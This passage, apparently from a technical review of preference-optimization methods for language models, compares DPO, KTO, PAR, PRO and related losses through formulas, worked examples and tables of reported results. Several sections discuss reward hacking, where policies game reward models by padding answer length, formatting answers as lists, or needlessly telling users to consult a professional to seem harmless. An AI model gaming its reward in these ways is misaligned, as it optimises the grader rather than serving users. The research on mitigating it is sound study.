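Suppose two answers would beat the reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. People would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it. With β at 1, training on the raw rewards would still favour the better answer by a factor of 10, while training on $u$ would favour it by a factor of only 1.01.

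For harmlessness, the reference answer was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the SFT model and trained networks on the answers' scores to predict the 85th percentile for each prompt. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. At every distance from the SFT model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one. It also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists to seem helpful and telling users to consult a professional to seem harmless.

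Neither part of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting the reference reward without the curve made no difference, which fits the argument that such a constant cancels when the policy samples its own answers. Using the curve with a fixed reference point of zero did worse than the raw reward. Zero has no fixed meaning on a reward model's scale, so on some prompts the curve flattened while the answers were still poor.

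Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ itself, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). The difference shows in the five answers from the opening example, with the reference answer at 2.5:

| Reward | Gap | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Sigmoid minus its group mean (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.5 | −0.20 | 0.82 | +0.41 |
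| 3 | +0.5 | −0.47 | 0.62 | +0.22 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.97 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.70 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| −1 | −3.5 | −3.53 | 0.03 | −0.38 |

The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so it puts the most weight on improving the worst answers. The sigmoid flattens at both ends. Its values are all positive, and PPO and GRPO still subtract their own baseline, so the reference answer does not by itself determine which answers training pushes up. With GRPO, the answer with a reward of 2 moves from slightly above average to slightly below average after shaping.

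Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one pass through UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 compared the results with the SFT model's answers, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate against SFT (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Raw reward minus running mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
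| Raw reward rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid of the gap | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid of the gap (PAR) | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model, and so did subtracting a running mean from it. Rescaling the reward between its minimum and maximum uses neither a reference answer nor a curve, yet it came within four points of PAR, so much of PAR's benefit seems to come from keeping rewards between fixed limits. A stronger KL penalty or a simple cap on the reward also reduced the hacking, so the collapse with the raw reward was not inevitable.

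Fu and colleagues found that sigmoid-like curves gave higher win rates when they first subtracted the reference reward. The policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the reference answers, so the gap between its reward and the reference reward starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. They also tried a steeper curve centred 3 points above the reference reward. At a gap of zero, its slope is 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. With this curve, the policy learned slowly at first and began reward hacking later in training.

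The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Its final win rate was far higher than the raw reward's, but it still fell during training while the reward kept rising. The models, data and judges all differed, so the cause is hard to identify. PAR also improved PPO on a second dataset, but its effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that GRPO doesn't use. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and limiting the rewards prevents this.

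### How the reference points compare

| Method | What it averages | Shared or per prompt | How it gets the value | Do gradients flow through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Log-ratios of mismatched answers | Shared within a microbatch | Estimates it at each step | No |
| APO-zero, NCA | Nothing | Shared by all prompts | Fixes it at 0 | No |
| DRO | Reward minus implicit reward, over the dataset's answers | Per prompt | Learns it with a second network | Only into that network |
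| QRPO | Nothing, after ranking answers within each prompt | Shared by all prompts | Calculates it from β | No |
| GRPO | Rewards of the policy's fresh answers | Per prompt | Estimates it at each step | No |
| Log-sigmoid shaping | Nothing; uses a stock answer's reward or a high percentile | Per prompt | Scores the answer or predicts the percentile | No |
| PAR | Nothing, or results from several reference answers | Per prompt | Scores the reference answers | No |

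The policy cannot reduce its loss by moving the reference point in any of these methods. Gradients do flow through the reference point in DPO, if the rejected answer's reward is treated as one, and in the second term of APO-down.

### Diffusion models and long texts

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image, or a sequence of robot movements, remains. Nobody can cheaply compute the exact probability of the result, so KTO's log-ratio is unavailable. Diffusion-KTO, from 2024, replaces it with a difference in prediction errors. Training adds noise $\varepsilon$ to an example, and the policy and the reference model each try to predict that noise. The reward is the amount by which the policy's squared error is smaller:

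$$a = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(q\,(\beta a - Q_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two predictions, and $q$ is 1 for a good example and −1 for a bad one. The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ approximates a KL divergence and, as in KTO, cannot go below zero.

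Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, tested this loss on robot arms that fold clothes. Their printed formula swaps the two errors, which would reward the worse prediction. The nine tasks were three ways of folding each of three garments. For each task, they trained a policy on 60 demonstrations of the preferred way and 60 of another way, then ran it ten times and scored the correct moves from 0 to 1. They also tested RKO, their variant of KTO, which gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike.

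| Method | Tasks with the best score | Average score over the nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred demonstrations only | 0 | 0.56 |
| Diffusion version of DPO | 0 | 0.55 |
| Relative preference optimization, which compares each good example with all the bad ones in a batch | 2 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 3 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 4 | 0.69 |

The standard deviations over ten runs were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so chance could easily explain which method won any single task. Over all nine tasks, KTO leads DPO by about 2.4 standard errors, which is less likely to be due to chance, but the difference between KTO and RKO is well within the noise. The two losses also differ in more than the reference point, so the test shows that KTO carries over to robot movements but not which part of it helps.

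Long texts pose a different problem, because a label of good or bad gives little information about an essay that is fluent but poorly organised. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with GRACE-KTO, which combines KTO with comparisons within a group of answers to the same request. It ranks the answers on several aspects of writing quality and adds up each answer's ranks. An answer ranked first for fluency and fourth for organisation would have a total of 5, the same as one ranked second and third. GRACE-KTO then normalises these totals within each group and across the whole dataset, and uses them to weight each answer in training. As with GRPO's average, the same essay can therefore score well in a weak group and badly in a strong one. GRACE-KTO outperformed standard KTO on both automatic measures and model judges' ratings.

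## How does learning from scored answers differ mathematically from learning from pairs?

GRPO's group mean and PAR's reference answer both remove whatever a reward model adds to every answer to a prompt. DPO achieves the same without a reference point. A prompt-level shift adds one amount $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to the prompt $x$, and

$$\big(r_w + c(x)\big) - \big(r_l + c(x)\big) = r_w - r_l$$

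so a pairwise loss stays the same, while a pointwise loss changes, as in the wine-stain example.

### Do the pushes on a prompt's answers cancel?

Gorbatovski and colleagues express this difference in terms of gradients. They take the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score and add up the slopes for one prompt:

$$G(x) = \sum_y \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y)}$$

If every score for the prompt rose by a small amount ε, the loss would change by ε × G(x). A general rise in scores therefore reduces the loss when G(x) is negative, and a general fall reduces it when G(x) is positive.

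In a pairwise loss $\phi(r_w - r_l)$, each pair contributes $\phi'$ to G through the preferred answer and $-\phi'$ through the rejected one. These cancel, so G is zero however many pairs a prompt has, even if the same answer wins one comparison and loses another. In a pointwise loss $\psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$, each pair contributes $\psi_+'(r_w) + \psi_-'(r_l)$, which need not be zero.

In the wine-stain example, the scaled rewards were 0.3 for cold water and −0.1 for the hot iron. The DPO slopes are −0.40 and +0.40. For the classifier loss with a reference point of 0, they are −0.43 and +0.48, which leaves +0.05. The table shows G for these rewards and for the same rewards after two prompt-level shifts:

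| Rewards | DPO | Classifier loss, reference point 0 | KTO loss, reference point 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| −0.7 and −1.1 (shifted by −1) | 0 | −0.42 | −0.034 |
| 2.3 and 1.9 (shifted by +2) | 0 | +0.78 | +0.030 |

Both pointwise losses raise the level when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. Under the classifier loss, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the two rewards are equally far above and below the reference point. KTO corrects the level much more weakly because its curve flattens on both sides. Estimating $z_0$ changes where the pushes cancel, but they still do not cancel in general, because KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

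These sums show which changes lower the loss, but a model may be unable to make exactly those changes. Gorbatovski and colleagues stress that the uniform shift is hypothetical. A language model cannot raise the probability of every possible answer at once, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But it can easily raise or lower the probabilities of the two answers in the dataset together, by taking probability from other possible answers or giving it to them.

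### How both answers can become less probable

Since DPO exerts no net push on the level, the level can end up almost anywhere. Suppose a prompt has two labelled answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.6 for everything else, and β is 1. Here are three possible policies, with the reference point at 0 for the two pointwise losses:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Everything else | DPO loss | Classifier loss | KTO loss |
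|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.9993 | 0.15 | 5.81 | 1.00 |

The preferred answer is six times as probable as the rejected one in every row, so the DPO loss is the same. But the first policy usually gives the preferred answer, while the third almost never gives either answer. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

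Underdetermination explains why DPO allows the probabilities to fall, but not why they so often do. If the model stored a separate adjustable number for each answer, a small DPO step would always make the preferred answer more probable. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so a step that lowers one answer also affects others. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, and to a first approximation the log-probabilities change in proportion to

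$$\Delta \log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Suppose the squared lengths of $g_w$ and $g_l$ are 4 and 9. If the product is 1, the preferred answer gains 3 units and the rejected one loses 8. If the product is 5, the preferred answer loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 4. The gap still widens by 3, so the DPO loss still falls.

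*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several groups have blamed the falling probabilities on pairs with similar preferred and rejected answers, although they measured similarity differently. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a small test with four kinds of answer: a preferred one, a rejected one, an unrelated one, and a version of the preferred answer with a few words changed. When the answers were independent, one training step raised the probability of the preferred answer, lowered that of the rejected one and barely affected that of the unrelated one. The researchers call the spread of an update between related answers "semantic spillover" and consider it a possible cause of the fall.

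The theoretical analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that the lost probability may move to answers that were already very probable, whether or not anyone would like them. The damage depends on the task. Many different replies to a request for advice may be acceptable, but a mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so if one loses probability, its replacement is likely to be wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives this as the reason several studies have found that DPO harms performance in mathematics and reasoning.

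*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness through the objective that DPO is meant to solve. That objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model on any possible answer. The paper proves that the same DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes the policy only on the answers in the dataset and has very different solutions.

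To see why, write $t$ for the policy's probability of a labelled answer divided by the reference model's. The KL charge for that answer is proportional to $t\log t$. This has its minimum at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where it is negative. When the charge covers all answers, the probability given up by one must go to others that also carry a charge. When it covers only the labelled answers, the policy can move the probability to an unlabelled answer for free. If the best unlabelled answer has reward $R$ and a labelled one has reward $r \le R$, setting the slope to zero gives

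$$t = \exp\!\Big(-1 - \frac{R - r}{\beta}\Big)$$

Even if the labelled answer is as good as any other, its probability falls to 37% of its original value. If it is worse by 0.1 and β is 0.1, it falls to 14% of that value. Some unlabelled answer is likely to be at least as good, since a prompt typically has two labelled answers and an enormous number of unlabelled ones. The proof shows only that the DPO loss allows this solution, not that training ends there.

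### Putting back what DPO leaves out

Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into two parts and locate the problem in one of them. For a single pair, let $u = \hat r_1 - \hat r_2$ be the difference between the implicit rewards and $p$ the share of people who prefer the first answer. Since $\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u) = u$, the loss can be rearranged:

$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u) = -\big(p - \tfrac12\big)\,u \;-\; \tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(u) + \log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

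The first part, which Guo and colleagues call the optimizer, raises the reward of the more popular answer and lowers the reward of the other. If all the labels agree, it pushes each reward with a constant weight of one half. It is a pointwise signal that in effect marks each answer as good or bad. The second part, the regularizer, does not depend on the labels. It is smallest when $u$ is 0 and grows as the two rewards move apart, so it limits how far the policy separates them. For the wine-stain pair, where $u$ is 0.4, the parts are −0.20 and 0.71, which add up to the loss of 0.51.

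DPO computes the regularizer only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap between the two answers, not on the level they share. The full regularizer would compare every answer with every other, labelled or not. If both labelled answers then fell together, a gap would open between them and all the unlabelled answers, and the regularizer would rise.

With the full regularizer, Guo and colleagues prove that at any optimum all unlabelled answers have the same ratio of policy to reference-model probability, a constant $C$. The ratio is above $C$ for answers with a favourable score and below it for those with an unfavourable score. The logarithm of $C$ therefore acts as a reference point. Its value follows from the requirement that all probabilities sum to 1, so nobody chooses it.

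Comparing every possible answer is infeasible, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all unlabelled answers as a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so PRO needs no extra samples and almost no extra computation. In the version for pairs, PRO adds comparisons between each labelled answer and the hyper response, and treats each as an even split of opinion. For the three policies in the earlier table, these comparisons would add 1.74, 2.75 and 7.22 to the loss, before weighting, so the third policy would no longer score as well as the first.

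The hyper response fixes the total probability of the unlabelled answers, but not how the policy divides it among them. Guo and colleagues consider this much less serious, because nearly all of those answers start out extremely improbable and their total probability cannot keep growing.

PRO was tested on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations with β at 0.1. The experiment used answer length as a sign of reward hacking. DPO's answers grew sharply longer during training, and its win rate, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, fell substantially. With PRO, answer length and win rate both stayed close to their first measured values. KTO did worse than its loss would suggest, given that the loss depends on the level. Its average answer grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens, and its win rate fell by 6.6%.

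KTO's flat curve may be part of the reason. In the last row of the earlier table, KTO barely pushes the preferred answer back up, while the classifier loss would push at almost full strength. A pointwise loss therefore has a preferred level, but the shape of the curve affects whether training keeps the policy near it.

Two other remedies leave DPO's structure mostly in place. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds an SFT term that raises the preferred answer's probability and a penalty that keeps the rejected answer's tokens from becoming extremely improbable. With the SFT term, the score gradients no longer cancel, so the loss becomes partly pointwise. Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides β by $t$, so an answer's effective β doubles if its probability halves.

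SquaredPO is still pairwise, but it compares $\log t / t$ for the two answers instead of $\log t$, so halving both probabilities changes the loss. The loss falls from 0.16 for the first policy in the table to practically 0 for the second. SquaredPO reduces displacement because small differences between the answers soon produce a large gap once the probabilities start to fall, so training on the pair stops early. It does not push the probabilities back up after they have fallen. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and found competitive quality and less displacement than with DPO.

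### What fixing the level may cost

A pointwise loss keeps adjusting the level even after the policy ranks a prompt's answers correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this uses up the model's capacity, the limited range of patterns it can learn. They define the prompt-level bias $b(x)$ as the average score of a prompt's answers in the dataset. They hypothesize that a pointwise loss makes the model "unlearn" this bias, while a pairwise loss does not affect it and so leaves more capacity for correcting the answers the model still ranks wrongly.

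They expect the difference to appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If a task is easy, the model can remove the bias and still learn the ranking. If the task is very hard, the model can do neither, and pairwise and pointwise losses perform equally badly. This would explain why pairwise losses beat pointwise ones in some of their benchmarks and tied with them in others.

To test the idea in isolation, they built an artificial task. Each prompt is a random number between 0 and 1, and each of its two answers has a random quality score. They shifted each pair of scores so that their average was zero, then added 0.9 to both scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The answer with the higher score was preferred. A tiny neural network received the prompt and one answer's score and returned a reward. They varied the network's capacity by giving its single hidden layer one to eight units.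 They trained it on 80% of 2,000 such pairs, tested it on the rest, and averaged every result over 1,000 random seeds.

Besides accuracy, they measured how much of the variation in the rewards lay between prompts, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC}_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the prompts' average rewards}}{\text{variance of all rewards}} - 1$$

If one prompt's two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and another's have 5 and 4, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.88. The prompts' average rewards are 0.5 and 4.5, and subtracting them gives each prompt rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. This lowers the ICC to −1 but doesn't change how the answers to each prompt are ranked.

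Without the added 0.9, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With it, the four pointwise losses (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) reduced the ICC, more so with three hidden units than with one, while the pairwise losses left it higher. The accuracy of the two groups overlapped with one hidden unit, differed most clearly with three, and converged above four.

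The results follow the predicted pattern, but the task favours pairwise losses by construction. The network receives the answer's score as an input, so it could rank every pair correctly by copying that input to its output, which is all a pairwise loss requires. A pointwise loss with its reference point at zero also requires the network to subtract 0.9 from the scores for half the prompts, which the accuracy test does not measure. One hidden unit is enough for copying, so the overlap at that size cannot be explained simply by the network being unable to represent the ranking. The results are therefore only loosely comparable to those from large models on hard datasets.

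Evidence from real models is weaker. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the ICC of the best model from each method. The pairwise losses had done better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, and their ICC was higher there, as predicted. The ICC results were mixed for a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data and on Reddit summaries. They limit their conclusions to fixed datasets of pairs, since a policy that trains on its own fresh answers may behave differently.

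A study of reward models tests the cost of learning a level more directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained models to predict people's ratings of answers. They split the squared error for each prompt into two parts, one for the differences between its answers and one for their average. Three versions of the training shared the same starting model, data and random seeds. In one, the average reward for each prompt had to match the average rating. In another, it had to match the average rating of a randomly assigned prompt. The last version dropped the average from the loss altogether. These are the shares of pairs that the models ranked correctly within a prompt:

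| Training data and model | Correct averages | Shuffled averages | No averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, Qwen3 0.6B | 73.4% | – | 74.2% |
| HelpSteer, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.3% | – | 76.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.1% | 66.4% | 65.0% |

On HelpSteer, learning the level lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at both sizes, which fits the capacity account. On HelpSteer2, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and even shuffled averages, which give the model a meaningless level to learn, did better than no averages. These results show that learning a level need not harm the ranking, but they do not refute the hypothesis, because a reward model differs from a policy and matching a rating differs from pushing rewards to either side of zero.

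The level can also carry useful information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 1.7B models to pick the best 30% of answers across all the HelpSteer prompts, the model with correct averages chose answers that people had rated 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those chosen by the model without averages. Filtering a dataset requires such comparisons between prompts. A policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt, so the level matters there because it determines how much probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

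The disadvantage, if it is real, comes from where the reference point is, not from scoring answers separately. If each prompt had its own reference point at the midpoint of its two rewards, G would be zero for the classifier loss. The pointwise losses in the artificial task used fixed reference points or fixed targets shared by all prompts. The task did not include KTO or BCO, but both also share one reference point across prompts, so the same argument would apply to them.

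### Does a prompt-level shift change human value?

Ethayarajh and colleagues use shift invariance to argue for KTO. Their Theorem 4.2 compares a reward function $r_a(x,y)$ with a shifted one, $r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x)$. Both lead to the same optimal policy and the same Bradley-Terry preferences, but they give different human values, which are computed by subtracting a reference point from the reward and applying the logistic curve. The researchers conclude that maximizing the likelihood of observed preferences does not necessarily maximize human value.

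The proof compares $\sigma(r_a - z_0)$ with $\sigma(r_a + h - z_0)$, so $z_0$ stays the same while the rewards shift. If the reference point is instead the average reward of answers to the same prompt, as in their own general definition of a human-aware loss, it shifts too:

$$\big(r_a(x,y) + h(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[r_a(x,y') + h(x)\big] = r_a(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[r_a(x,y')\big]$$

The shift cancels, and so does the difference in value. In the two-answer example from the first section, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 1, the best policy's average reward of 0.73 can serve as the reference point. Now add 2 to both rewards:

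| Rewards | Reference point | Value of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 and 0.33 |
| 3 and 2 | Fixed at 0.73 | 0.91 and 0.78 |
| 3 and 2 | Average over a batch of four prompts, 1.23 | 0.85 and 0.68 |
| 3 and 2 | Average for this prompt, 2.73 | 0.57 and 0.33 |

The third row assumes that the average over the batch was also 0.73 before the shift and that only this prompt shifted. The theorem therefore needs a reference point that is fixed or shared between prompts. KTO's practical estimate meets this condition because it is shared within a microbatch, but the ideal reference point it replaces does not, because that is the KL divergence for each individual prompt.

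The theorem is also difficult to apply to KTO because KTO calculates value from the implicit reward, which at the best policy is the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Adding 2 to both true rewards also adds 2 to $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the implicit rewards stay at 0.38 and −0.62. KTO therefore calculates the same values for both reward functions, whatever the reference point. The theorem is about the value that people would get from the true rewards, but KTO's loss cannot distinguish between these two sets of true rewards.

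The theorem is reasonable as a claim about people, since a comparison does not show whether a user likes both answers or neither. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also use it to explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. They made KTO's labels in that experiment by splitting preference pairs, so the labels contained no more information than the pairs about how much users liked each answer. The theorem is therefore an unlikely explanation for the larger lead.

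### What happens when labels contradict each other?

Theorem 4.3 concerns labellers who disagree. Suppose 60% prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The model can give only these two answers, β is 0.1, and the reference model is 100 times as likely to give B as A.

The DPO loss for this prompt is $-0.6\log\sigma(u) - 0.4\log\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is A's implicit reward minus B's. It is smallest when $\sigma(u)$ equals 0.6, so that the predicted preferences match the observed ones. This means $u = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. Dividing by β and converting back to probabilities gives

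$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{57.7}{100} = 0.577$$

so the policy gives A with a probability of about 37%. It raised A from 1% but still favours the answer that most people like less.

KTO splits each comparison into two labels. A is marked good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time, and B the reverse. With equal weights, and with $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the two answers' rewards minus the reference point, times β, the loss is

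$$\big[0.6\,(1-\sigma(u_A)) + 0.4\,\sigma(u_A)\big] + \big[0.4\,(1-\sigma(u_B)) + 0.6\,\sigma(u_B)\big] = 1 - 0.2\,\sigma(u_A) + 0.2\,\sigma(u_B)$$

The loss always falls as A's reward rises and B's reward falls, so the optimal policy always gives A. The proof holds the reference point constant, but in this example the result is the same if $z_0$ is the true KL divergence. The loss is then 0.98 at DPO's solution and 0.90 when the policy always gives A.

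KTO would approach this optimum slowly. The conflicting labels partly cancel, so the net gradient on each answer is a fifth of what it would be if everyone agreed, and it shrinks as the rewards move away from the reference point.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as a better worst case for KTO. Whether it is better depends on the objective. DPO's answer is the correct solution to the KL-penalised problem from which it comes. With B's true reward set to 0, A's is 0.405, and the objective is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence:

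| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| DPO's optimum | 37% | 0.148 | 1.04 | 0.045 |
| KTO's optimum | 100% | 0.405 | 4.62 | −0.056 |

By this measure, KTO's optimum is worse than no training. A developer who thinks DPO has stayed too close to the reference model can lower β. Below 0.088, DPO's optimum favours A, and at 0.05 it gives A 97% of the time. KTO's optimum does not depend on β, the reference model or the size of the majority, so it would always give A even if the majority were only 51 to 49.

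Whether KTO's answer is the right one also depends on why the labellers disagree. If A is a correct solution and 40% of them misread the question, the majority's answer, which KTO produces, is the right one. If the two groups want different things, KTO's optimal policy never gives the answer the minority prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. They also warn that it could make people's preferences more alike, since the models people use influence what they like.

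DPO does not represent the minority in proportion to its size either. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability and β were 0.1, DPO's optimum would produce A 98% of the time. It would match the 60:40 split only if β were 1. DPO's higher probability for B in the theorem's example comes from the reference model's strong initial preference.

KTO's majority rule also requires the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to be equal or nearly so. With a majority of $p$ for A and general weights, the parts of the loss that depend on the policy are

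$$\big[(1-p)\lambda_U - p\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(u_A) \;+\; \big[p\lambda_U - (1-p)\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(u_B)$$

Training pushes an answer up when the bracket in front of it is negative. For A, this requires $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ to exceed $(1-p)/p$, and for B it requires $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ to exceed $p/(1-p)$. There are three cases:

| Majority for A | Both pushed down if $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ is below | A up, B down | Both pushed up if $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ is above |
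|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.82 | between | 1.22 |
| 60% | 0.67 | between | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.43 | between | 2.33 |
| 90% | 0.11 | between | 9.00 |

Each comparison yields one good and one bad label, so the KTO paper's recommended range for $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ is 1 to 1.5. For a 60:40 split, KTO stops pushing B down exactly at the upper end of that range. For a 55:45 split, KTO pushes both answers up in the upper half of the range.

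When both pushes are upward and only two answers exist, raising one answer's probability lowers the other's, and the policy no longer puts all its probability on A. With $\lambda_D$ at 2, $\lambda_U$ at 1 and the reference point fixed at 0, the optimal policy in the 60:40 example gives A about 79% of the time. If other answers exist, A and B can both gain probability from them.

Weights that imitate loss aversion have the opposite effect. With $\lambda_U$ at 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate, and $\lambda_D$ at 1, the ratio $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ is 0.44, and KTO would make both answers less probable when labellers split 60:40. Training would make A more probable only if more than 69% of labellers supported it.

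## Which trains the better model from the same data?

Splitting preference pairs into good and bad answers for KTO discards the comparison between them, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expected KTO to need more data to make up for the weaker signal. Instead, it matched or beat DPO on the same pairs. Some later experiments have favored KTO and others DPO.

### The first comparisons, from 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia base models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three of Meta's first Llama base models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion, on a mix of three human preference datasets. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the example answers that SFT would have imitated, based on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. KTO and DPO both used DPO's default learning rate and a β of 0.1.

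After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons). The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain capacity before the choice of loss matters. In a related experiment with the same models and data, preference training added almost nothing to SFT up to 7 billion parameters, so KTO and DPO had little room to differ on the smaller models.

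Without SFT, DPO models rambled and invented entire conversations, while KTO models kept answers at roughly their original length. A judge who values conciseness will mark down rambling, which probably explains part of KTO's lead. KTO was also the only method in the comparison that did about as well without SFT as after it on the two largest Llama models.

The most quoted result comes from Zephyr-SFT, the model used in the ablations discussed earlier. The comparison included Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), a pairwise method that needs no reference model.

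| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-SFT | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| with DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| with ORPO | 57.1 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
| with KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. If the test had 200 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the gap is 27 questions, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But DPO barely changed the starting model's score, and every KTO variant in the ablations beat DPO, including the straight-line version that sharply lowered the BBH score. The gap may therefore reflect a poor DPO run as much as a good KTO run.

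Ethayarajh and colleagues also had people judge the models' answers. They trained Mistral 7B with each method on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, and took 256 prompts from its test set. They dropped questions that required specialist knowledge, such as programming, which left 214. Paid annotators chose between each model's answer and the dataset's own answer.

| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate | Difference |
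|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 points |

The ± figures are 90% intervals. The difference is significant with human judges (p < 0.05) but not with GPT-4. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO's margin is larger when people judge, which they explain with the shift-invariance theorem. However, the two margins differ by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent. The experiment is good evidence that people preferred the KTO model, but weak evidence that people and GPT-4 disagree about how much better it was. The intervals also cover only the choice of prompts and not the variation between training runs, which could be as large as these differences.

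### A tuned comparison of eight methods

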